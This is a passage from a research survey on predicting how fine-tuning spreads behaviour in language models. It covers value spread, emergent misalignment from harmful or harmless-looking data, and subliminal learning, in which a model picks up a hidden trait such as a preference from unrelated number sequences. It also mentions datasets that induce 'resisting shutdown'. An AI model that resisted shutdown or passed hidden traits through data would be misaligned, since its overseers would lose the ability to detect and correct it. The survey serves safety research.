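Some of the asymmetry may arise because one value's training data is more forceful than another's and moves everything further, or because some values are easier to change whatever the training. A forecaster could correct for this by adding two numbers per value to the distance, one for how much it tends to move other values and one for how easily it moves. This would leave most of the gap, because the best predictor is still far below what a symmetric measure could achieve.

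### How much depends on the training data

Across the eight matrices, the way the researchers taught a value affected its spread more than the choice of base model did. Matrices from two different base models correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the models learned the values by the same method, and so from the same data. The correlation was only 0.60 to 0.69 when the same base model learned them by different methods and from different data.

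The training method and the data changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. The supervised runs also started from models that had only been pretrained, while the DPO runs started from models that had already learned to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a fixed vector for honesty cannot explain why two honesty datasets have different side effects.

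Liu and colleagues also computed vectors from the actual training data, the DPO pairs, for the smaller models. Predictions from persona vectors improved modestly, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and predictions from gradient directions became significantly worse. The researchers suggest that the generic examples show a sharper contrast between following a value and violating it.

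The similarities between persona vectors were also consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues regard this as early evidence that different models share a space of values. This consistency doesn't make the predictions more accurate, because the similarities could match across models and still lead to wrong predictions for the same pairs.

Running the same fine-tuning on another model predicts spread much better than any of the five representations, though it takes far more compute. The same was true in a pilot study, described in *may research note*, which trained Olmo-2-7B-SFT on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies. Spread correlated at about 0.32 with similarity between persona vectors and at about 0.63 with the results of training another model. Even when the researcher changed only how the data was split into training and test sets,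 the resulting matrices of spread correlated at 0.8. These figures are rough because the pilot had only 72 pairs of different prohibitions.

### Sets of values that fit together

A real constitution contains too many values to fine-tune a model on every combination, so Liu and colleagues tested whether persona vectors could predict how firmly a model holds a set of six values. They defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the persona vectors of its values, then trained Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets with 12,000 preference pairs.

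To test robustness, they inserted a reply that violated the trained values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". They measured robustness by how often the model then returned to its values, adjusted for how well it followed them without the inserted reply. The Spearman correlation between coherence and robustness was 0.43. With 64 sets, this is compatible with a true value from about 0.21 to 0.61. Two alternative measures of robustness gave correlations of 0.58 and 0.62.

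Coherence computed from descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant. But this comparison favours persona vectors, because Liu and colleagues selected the 64 sets to cover a wide range of coherence as measured by persona vectors. Widening the range of a variable tends to raise its correlations, as Rammouz and colleagues found with accuracy on different domains. The sets may have varied much less in coherence computed from descriptions.

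Groups of values based on persona vectors also matched the side effects of training better than two existing classifications did. Liu and colleagues used the vectors to sort 266 values, collected from conversations with Claude, into four groups, then checked whether values in the same group had similar side effects in the training experiments. The match was 2.61 standard deviations better than for random groups of the same sizes, compared with 0.95 and 1.62 for the existing classifications. It may be more realistic for developers to use these vectors to identify a value's group than to predict side effects between individual pairs of values.

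### Side effects that appear whatever the value

Some side effects hardly depend on which value a developer trains. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach 15 values to eight models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Training on any of the 15 values, including deception and violence, made the models more likely to validate the user and express empathy. Many of the other results were what one would expect, such as models trained on creativity also expressing innovation and models trained on justice also expressing fairness.

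Distance between values cannot explain this kind of effect, because deception and empathy are presumably at very different distances from validation. The cause may be something the preference datasets have in common. Arora and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with the originals. Comparing them with models trained on randomly chosen preference pairs as well would show whether the individual values contributed anything. The secure-code control served the same purpose in the work on emergent misalignment.

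The effects on safety were less uniform. Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and counted refusals. Training on empathy, honesty or legality raised the refusal rate, while training on violence or deception lowered it. Training on creativity, which few developers would consider dangerous, lowered it the most.

The models also had a system prompt that told them to express the target value, which weakens these results as evidence about fine-tuning. The table shows how often four of the models expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

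| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, pretrained only | 1.9% | 1.6% | 5.4% | 18.7% |
| Mistral, pretrained only | 1.6% | 1.9% | 10.5% | 26.2% |
| OLMo-2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the two Instruct models, which had already learned to act as assistants, the prompt produced nearly all of the effect. The changes in refusals and validating language were measured with the prompt and the training combined, so they may be due to the prompt as much as to the training.

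Another problem is that a dataset selected for one value may also train others directly. Arora and colleagues used two larger models to label which of the 15 values appeared in the preferred responses, and found about five per response. A dataset selected for justice therefore probably also contains many examples of fairness, so a model trained on it would learn fairness directly rather than through spread. Liu and colleagues assigned each preference pair to only one value, but a pair could still be relevant to others, so their matrices may also reflect some direct training.

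### What a preference dataset rewards

If a model learns more from a dataset than the label suggests, a developer could examine the data before training on it. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to do this for preference data. They embed both responses in each pair, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences. About four features are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

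In data from LMArena, where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, another widely used dataset, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusal.

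Movva and colleagues then tested the effect of the refusal feature by training a reward model, which scores responses for use in later training, on the LMArena data. Its accuracy was 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would give 25%. After they reversed the preference in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no loss in other areas. Reversing preferences doesn't change the prompts or responses, so a distance computed from the texts alone would stay the same. The experiment shows that the method can find a cause of unsafe behaviour in a dataset. However, the method does not forecast how far that behaviour will spread, and the experiment tested a reward model, not a chatbot trained with it.

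### Projecting a dataset onto persona vectors

Researchers can use persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and others introduced in 2025, to study trait change in two ways. They can project the training data onto a persona vector, which requires only the data and the original model and so can serve as a forecast. They can also measure how far fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations along the vector. This requires the fine-tuned model, so it can help to monitor or explain a change but not to predict it.

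Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, used projection to forecast how DPO would change the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model whose training data are public. The prediction for a value *v* is

average over all pairs of (*h*(preferred) − *h*(rejected)) · *v*

where *h* is the model's activation vector for a response and *v* is the value's vector. If the preferred responses tend to lie further along *v* than the rejected ones, the value gets a high score. The scores are useful only for ranking values against each other. Value vectors may share a large generic component with which almost any dataset would align, so a positive score does not by itself mean that the value will become stronger.

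The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, much higher than the 0.45 in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the model had mainly become less likely to refuse requests, and Sun and colleagues concluded that their method was probably detecting this one change. In the test they used, the best possible response for some values was nearly always a refusal. When refusals became rarer, all these values fell, so a method that predicted only the fall in refusals would have ranked many of them correctly.

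*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a longer account of the project, describes a new test without refusals. Changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly. Two directions accounted for much of the variation among the value vectors, one from safe to unsafe values and the other from emotion to logic. Many of Liu and colleagues' 66 values also concern when to help and when to be cautious, so a single direction of this kind might account for part of the correlation they found.

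The project also covered other models and datasets. Activations were better at predicting the effects of DPO, while text embeddings were generally better for supervised fine-tuning. An exception was a dataset of faulty code, which weakened some of the model's safety-related values. Text embeddings failed to predict this because the requests and answers look like ordinary programming, but activations predicted it moderately well. Three datasets of bad advice on medicine, finance and sports cause emergent misalignment. Their projections pointed in nearly the same direction despite the different topics, and the three fine-tuned models ended up with similar values. The projections did not predict how severely misaligned the models would become.

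In one dataset, the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the projection method predicted that DPO would make the model safer. The model became less safe, because even the preferred responses were much more harmful than what it would have written itself. To predict this, the method would have needed to compare the responses in each pair with the model's own, as well as with each other.

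In the other case, the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then trained a fresh copy on the same pairs with the preferences reversed. The projection predicts equal and opposite changes for the two runs. But the reversed pairs, which rewarded safer responses, changed the model more than the original pairs did. The starting model had already learned to be fairly safe, and pushing it further in that direction was easier than undoing its earlier training.

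## Comparing training prompts with the prompts where misbehaviour appears

A model fine-tuned on insecure code may give a harmful answer when a user says they are bored or asks how to make money quickly. Neither prompt is about programming, so anyone forecasting by topic would have predicted no spread.

Harmful fine-tuning might strengthen one general tendency to misbehave, in which case the training prompts would matter little and harmful answers would appear wherever a question allows them. Alternatively, the model might treat some questions like its training prompts for reasons other than topic. Comparing the representations of the questions with those of the training prompts should then show which questions are at risk.

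### One misalignment direction or several

The best-known evidence for a general tendency comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. They computed the difference between a fine-tuned model's average activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that models trained on different harmful datasets had similar difference vectors, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

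Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice may also misbehave through some of the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were fine-tuned separately on bad medical, risky financial and reckless sports advice. Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed activations along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies, which would almost never happen by chance. Restoring the original output of the top five heads reduced misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. The test used only nine prompts, but restoring randomly chosen heads had much less effect.

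These models all started from the same checkpoint. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Soligo and colleagues' models also shared a starting checkpoint, so neither result shows that different base models would converge. The three advice datasets also share a format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the format was responsible. They rewrote some of the datasets without changing the content, for example by turning medical advice into a Python function that returns the same bad recommendation. They also used a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The table shows the similarity between the resulting misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

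| Model | Training sets compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

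Bad medical advice was closer to a taste for bad music in the same format than to the same advice written as code. The code versions also produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions.

An intervention confirmed that the directions are not interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

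The datasets may still share structure that one average direction per dataset misses. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared the main directions along which activations differed for insecure code and for toxic text. The first direction for toxic text closely resembled the second for insecure code. But even a fully shared direction would not show a forecaster which questions push the model along it.

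### Distance from a question to the training data

Li and colleagues then tested whether they could use distance to identify those questions. Before fine-tuning, they took the model's activation vector at the last token of each question and computed its cosine distance from the average last-token vector of the training prompts.

They selected 822 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, keeping only those that had drawn an evil answer from a model instructed to be evil. They fully fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or one of the three advice datasets, for 12 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-5.4 scored each fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

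Questions closer to the training data received more evil answers. The Spearman correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. The relationship held at many layers. However, the −0.73 figure uses the best layer for each combination, chosen after seeing the results.

However, Li and colleagues calculated these correlations by sorting the questions by distance, dividing them into groups of at most 20, and comparing each group's distance with its mean evilness. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual questions. If evilness falls in a straight line with distance and otherwise varies independently, a correlation of −0.23 across single questions becomes about −0.73 across groups of 20. Distance would then explain only about 5% of the variation between single questions, though some of the rest is noise because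 each model answered each question only once. The method therefore looks better suited to choosing a batch of questions for a safety test than to predicting how a model will answer any one of them.

Distance may also predict misbehaviour simply because it tracks how open-ended a prompt is. A request for a recommendation leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request to translate a sentence. For the three advice datasets, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to the training data, so the two explanations are hard to separate. For insecure code, open-endedness and distance were not strongly related, so those results are better evidence that distance itself matters.

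The choice of distance measure can reverse the correlation. In Gemma-3-27B trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance was positively correlated with evilness, while cosine distance gave the expected negative correlation. This model's activation vectors are very long and point in nearly the same direction, so Euclidean distance mostly reflected their length.

Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil in a system prompt. On the 2,000 questions from which they had drawn the 822, the correlation averaged −0.75 across four models after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the evil prompt. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a general switch to an evil persona. However, the correlation under the evil prompt varied widely between models. It was −0.66 for Olmo and 0.69 for Gemma.

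Distance failed to predict evilness scores when the questions differed only in wording. Li and colleagues took eight standard questions and added one or a few random tokens to the end of each, making 200 versions. These additions barely change what a question means, but the evilness score for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Correlations between distance and evilness ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 for these versions and from −0.23 to 0.07 for paraphrases.

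Li and colleagues got stronger correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, with a direction they fitted by regression to the fine-tuned model's evilness scores on the 822 questions. Because fitting the direction requires such scores, a developer could use it to extend a safety test to new wordings but not to replace the test.

### Predicting scores for individual questions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted how harmful a model's answers to individual questions would be. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each test question. A language model then scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless).

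Each question has 150 predictors of the form (*a* · *d*)², where *a* is the question's last-layer activation vector in the model before this fine-tuning and *d* is one of 150 random directions. A lasso regression, which gives many predictors a weight of zero, related these predictors to the harmlessness scores. The table shows R-squared on questions left out of the fit.

| Fine-tuning data | Test questions | Last token | Average over tokens |
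|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 1,414 ordinary user questions | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice | 320 questions about harmful subjects | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Insecure code | 320 questions about harmful subjects | 0.38 | 0.22 |

Activations from a model that had only been pretrained gave similar results. For the ordinary questions, the typical error was about 20 points, compared with 26.5 for predicting the average score every time. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the scores, the regression explained none of the variation in them.

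The predictors can be computed before fine-tuning, but fitting the regression that combines them requires harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model. The result therefore shows that the original activations contain relevant information, but not that anyone could have used them to forecast this run. Forecasting would require fitting the regression to one fine-tuned model and then predicting the scores of another, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

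The regression also does not account for the training data. It may mainly detect questions that invite harmful answers regardless of what the model learned, and some questions did score consistently better than others across fine-tuned models. But the pattern changed with the training data, so the same regression could not be accurate for every dataset.

Zhang and colleagues measured the subspace overlap between the training prompts and each test question. They found the 128 directions along which the training prompts' activations varied most, then calculated how much of each test question's activation vector lay along them. For example, if the training prompts varied only along the first axis and a question's vector, measured from the training prompts' average, were (3, 4), its overlap would be 3/5 = 0.6.

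They compared this overlap with how similarly fine-tuning changed activations on the question and on the training prompts. For the last token's activations, a curve fitted to the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity at layer 32 and 26% at layer 64. For activations averaged over all tokens, it explained 25% at layer 32 and 18% at layer 64. Random directions explained at most 9%.

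Overlap thus predicts, at least at one layer, which questions' representations will shift in the same way as those of the training prompts. Predicting this shift is only a step towards predicting behaviour, because two questions' representations can shift in the same way even though only one of the questions may allow a harmful answer.

### Harmless training data and context confusion

In the experiments so far, most of the training answers were bad. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, used answers that were appropriate where the model learned them but harmful elsewhere. They call the resulting spread context confusion, and tested it on three pairs of domains:

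- **Gender equality.** The training examples select animals by sex, as farmers and breeders do. The test questions concern people, for example at work.
- **Privacy.** The training examples recommend keeping or sharing research data and open-source code. The test questions concern sensitive data, such as that of mobile app users.
- **Physical safety.** The training examples describe risky acts factually, such as animals jumping from cliffs or soldiers fighting. The test questions ask what people should do.

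GPT-5.6 Sol generated 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test questions for each domain. Bakman and colleagues removed the few training examples that a language model classified as misaligned, then fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models with three to eight billion parameters. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the four models.

| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the matching domain |
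|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The misbehaviour stayed mostly in the matching domain. Llama-3.2-3B, shown below, had the largest exception.

| Test questions | Before | After animal breeding | After research data | After risky acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.0% | 43.6% | 5.3% | 4.6% |
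| Privacy | 2.4% | 8.9% | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Physical safety | 25.8% | 20.9% | 18.2% | 31.4% |
| Standard emergent misalignment questions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

A developer who ran only the standard questions would have missed nearly all of this misbehaviour. The three misalignment directions were almost orthogonal, so these models had not learned one common tendency to be evil.

To check whether shared words caused the spread, Bakman and colleagues had a model paraphrase the test questions as differently as possible. They also told it to avoid the 20 words or word pieces that they found most encouraged misaligned answers. Rewording lowered misalignment on privacy, though rates stayed well above those of the original models, and had little consistent effect on physical safety. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' failure to predict the effects of rewording, because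 a behaviour can persist on average across rewordings while its rate varies unpredictably between them.

Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly even before fine-tuning. At the last token, activations for a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those for two training questions. Questions from two unrelated datasets were much less similar to the training questions. Fine-tuning also shifted activations for the training and test questions in similar directions. Adding the average shift from the training questions to the original model's activations on the test questions made it give misaligned answers.

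They explain this with a simplified linear layer, in which one weight update changes the outputs for similar inputs in similar ways. The argument covers only the activation factor of the tangent kernel and leaves out how later layers use the output.

To test whether the similarity causes the spread, researchers made the model's representations of the training questions less similar to those of the test questions during fine-tuning. At every layer, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the activation of each training-question token. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings.

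The models with this intervention also learned the training data less well. Their average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.94. If these are the usual averages per token, the typical probability of the correct next token was 27% with the intervention and 39% without it. Weaker learning could account for part of the reduction in misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one model and dataset, runs with higher training loss were better aligned. The correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84 on the questions about harmful subjects.

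The subtracted average also contains whatever most prompts have in common, so removing it may disrupt learning in ways unrelated to the test domain. A cleaner test would compare this run with one that subtracts an unrelated domain's average vector of the same length, stopping both runs at the same training loss.

The similarity between the training and test questions is also limited as evidence because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each test question to be a counterpart to a training example. One training question asks whether a wildlife survey should filter background signals out of its recordings or preserve them, and its counterpart asks about preserving background signals in recordings from a smart home. A forecaster instead has to search many domains for one that the model will confuse with the training data.

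An experiment with Dolly, an existing set of instructions and answers, comes closer to ordinary use. Bakman and colleagues found 391 examples in it that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if one doesn't want a flat tyre. Fine-tuning on these examples led to more misaligned answers to questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid. For comparison, they drew random sets of 391 Dolly examples and wrote matching test questions in the same way. Fine-tuning on the random sets increased misalignment much less. Closeness between training and test questions is therefore not enough to produce misalignment, because the learned behaviour must also be harmful in the new context.

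Knowing in advance where misbehaviour will appear would make it easy to prevent. Adding 50 good examples from the test domain to the training data brought misalignment on privacy down to the original rate, while up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help.

### Task and topic

If topic predicts spread poorly, the kind of request may predict it better. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from kind of request by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers for each of the 12 combinations, then tested every fine-tuned model on all 12.

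Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. The training task also determined how much misalignment the data caused overall. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the average misalignment rate across the 12 tests ranged from 24.2% after training on summaries to 62.7% after training on tutoring. When averaged by training topic, the rate ranged only from 45.5% to 47.9%.

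Part of the task effect comes from the test prompts. A summary leaves less room for coherent but harmful content than advice does, so few models will look misaligned on summaries. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for a misaligned answer, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment. This rating requires no activations, so it is a natural baseline for any distance measure.

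Behaviour trained on advice prompts also spreads strongly to tutoring prompts, and vice versa, perhaps because both tasks involve telling the user what to do. A forecaster who considered only that the tasks differ would miss this.

Askin and colleagues used an artificial dataset to control similarity directly. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of steps, where each task specified which steps to repeat. Every task had two possible rules, such as repeating the last step or the first, and they arbitrarily called one rule misaligned. They then taught the model the misaligned rule for one task in one domain. Use of that rule rose by 37 percentage points on average for the same task across domains, and by 41 and 34 points for two other tasks that also selected steps by position. For tasks with a different structure, it rose by at most about 5 points. Comparing the steps in the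 prompts would not have revealed this pattern, because the tasks used the same kinds of sequences.

The form of a prompt also matters for models trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), models trained on data that was only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when asked to respond in Python strings. The paper also examined inoculation prompting, which adds to the training examples an instruction that accounts for the bad behaviour. Statements that resembled this instruction in form could later trigger misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

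Sometimes the training text doesn't indicate where misalignment will appear. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher model on harmful answers for one task and topic, then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token. The student's training text was answers to general questions, with harmful answers removed. For Qwen3-14B, they separately varied the teacher and the model that wrote this text. The table shows the students' misalignment rates.

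| Teacher's harmful training | Harmful training of the model that wrote the text | Medical tutoring | Medical advice | Financial tutoring | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2% | 74.8% | 45.2% | 25.8% |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 26.5% |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0% | 20.8% | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5% | 22.2% | 10.5% | 24.5% |

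Changing the text made little difference. Changing the teacher shifted misalignment on medical tutoring by more than 50 points, even though the distance from the student's training text to the test prompts would have been the same for both teachers. The first row also has an exception to the rule about tasks, because misalignment from medical tutoring appeared more often in medical advice than in financial tutoring.

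### Differences between models and behaviours

Each of these studies reduced misbehaviour to a single score, which can hide where it has spread. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and excluded test questions from the same subject area as the training data. They expressed each behaviour's increase as a share of the largest possible increase, as Liu and colleagues did for values.

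Each fine-tuned model also answered the eight standard questions that many studies use. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to these questions, averaged over the models, but it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates of misaligned answers on the standard questions, the largest difference between them in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. A distance that predicts answers to the standard questions could therefore fail to predict deception or discrimination.

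The increase varied even more between models than between behaviours. Averaged over the 13 datasets, it was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.197 for Qwen3-32B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

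Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, which the paper suggests is due to how LoRA fits its architecture. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention, and in the other 48, LoRA did not modify the components that combine information from different tokens.

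## Forecasts made from the training data before fine-tuning

A developer who knows which questions to worry about can compare them with the training prompts, as Li and colleagues did. Often, though, the developer has only a new dataset and does not know how it will change the model, so the forecast has to come from the dataset and the model as it is before fine-tuning.

### Reading the data

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict the effects of fine-tuning by reading the training data. They showed 17 leading models 100 examples from each dataset and asked how likely fine-tuning on it was to cause a particular failure, such as deception. The forecasts had AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models did no better when forecasting the effects of their own fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.448.

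The small statistical model that reached 0.801 also depends on AI systems reading the data. An AI agent searches the whole dataset for corrupting patterns and writes a report, and a language model then rates how coherently the data push towards each of 16 failures. The statistical model relies more on the highest of these ratings than on the rating for the failure being predicted. The highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged, so data rated highly for one failure tend to cause others too.

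Reading the training data worked better on the datasets of Ye and colleagues. In 86% of trials, GPT-5.6 Sol picked a side effect that the dataset really had, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers. But only 57% of its picks were the effect that the dataset was designed to produce. Most of its other picks were "resisting shutdown". Because 67% of the datasets in the study had that effect, giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers' 63%.

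Most of the side effects also appeared in other models. Of the 6,575 datasets, all found using Qwen3-1.7B, 72% had the intended effect on five other models. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect AI readers identified correctly, but 53% for those that all three readers got wrong. The effects that are hardest to identify from the text therefore depend more on the model, which is a reason to use the model's activations or gradients in the forecast.

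### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves cats. They then have the teacher continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these sequences without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than the original model does.

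Keyword searches and careful reading cannot reveal a love of cats hidden in a list of numbers. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on four datasets of this kind, with GPT-4o as the reader. GPT-4o detected nothing, even though the prompt explained how subliminal learning works and named the bias to look for.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the effect with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vector here is the average difference between the teacher's activations under the cat-loving prompt and under a neutral one. The cat-loving prompt shifts the teacher's activations along this vector even while the teacher writes numbers, which slightly changes the numbers it picks. A student that learns to reproduce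 the numbers acquires a similar shift, which makes it favour cats when asked about animals.

Their interventions support this account. The numbers no longer passed on the trait when they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the prompt, and did pass it on when they added the vector without the prompt. Undoing the student's learned shift removed more than half of its preference for cats.

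The account can also be used to predict which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues added the vectors for 16 animals to the original model, one at a time, and recorded how often the model named each animal. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this rate had a correlation of 0.752 with the rate in students trained later, though with 16 animals the true value could be between about 0.41 and 0.91. The vectors for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, had no effect, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. The peacock vector worked well, but the student learned to prefer peacocks only after ten passes through the data instead of two. However, the calculation requires the teacher's system prompt, and a developer who has the prompt already knows which trait to look for.

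A forecaster who doesn't have the prompt that produced the data could test a list of suspected traits. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more probable each token becomes when the model has a prompt expressing the trait than when it has a neutral one. The trait prompts were paraphrases of the one that had produced the data. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in a sequence from an owl-loving teacher, and for 71% in one from a teacher prompted to be malicious. This suggests that a rough guess at the trait might be enough to detect it, but to detect a love of owls, the forecaster would still have to include owls in the list.

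The outcome also depends on how the model is fine-tuned. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning in any of three models. With LoRA, it appeared with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, though both fitted the numbers about equally well. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats was strongest at LoRA rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64.

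The system prompt matters even more. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under three system prompts. The first was "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The second replaced "Qwen" and "Alibaba Cloud" with "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI", and the third was empty. The table shows how often the rank-32 students mentioned wolves in their answers. The original rate was 8.9%.

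| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

Training under the ChatGPT prompt gave a narrowness of about 89 points. Zhao and colleagues' persona hierarchy model would predict wide spread here, because both named prompts describe an ordinary helpful assistant and probably have very similar representations. In the students trained under the Qwen prompt, switching off the LoRA correction only at the "Qwen" tokens removed most of the effect, so the effect depended on the name itself. A small difference between two contexts can therefore confine a behaviour if the model learns to rely on that difference.

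### Adding the data's average activations to the model

Wang and colleagues try to forecast such effects without the teacher's prompt. They run the original model on the training examples, record the activation vector at the last token of each, and average these vectors at every layer. They then ask the original model test questions, such as who its favourite leader is, while adding the average to its activations:

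*ã* = *a* + α*h*

Here *a* is the activation at some layer, *h* is the average for that layer, and α sets the strength. The forecast is the rate at which the altered model shows the behaviour. This method needs test questions that would reveal the trait but, unlike projection onto persona vectors, doesn't need a vector for it.

The main test used four datasets, each written by a teacher model with a strong preference for one subject: pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The panda dataset contained number sequences, and the other three contained short answers to simple requests, such as finding the average of 12 and 16. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the teacher's favourite.

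| Teacher's favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the increase, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. On average the forecasts were off by 40.5 points, only slightly better than the 46.0 for assuming no change. The forecasts put the four changes in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the forecast increases for Reagan and pandas differ by only 0.2 points, and those for the United Kingdom and New York by 0.4, so sampling noise could easily have reversed either pair.

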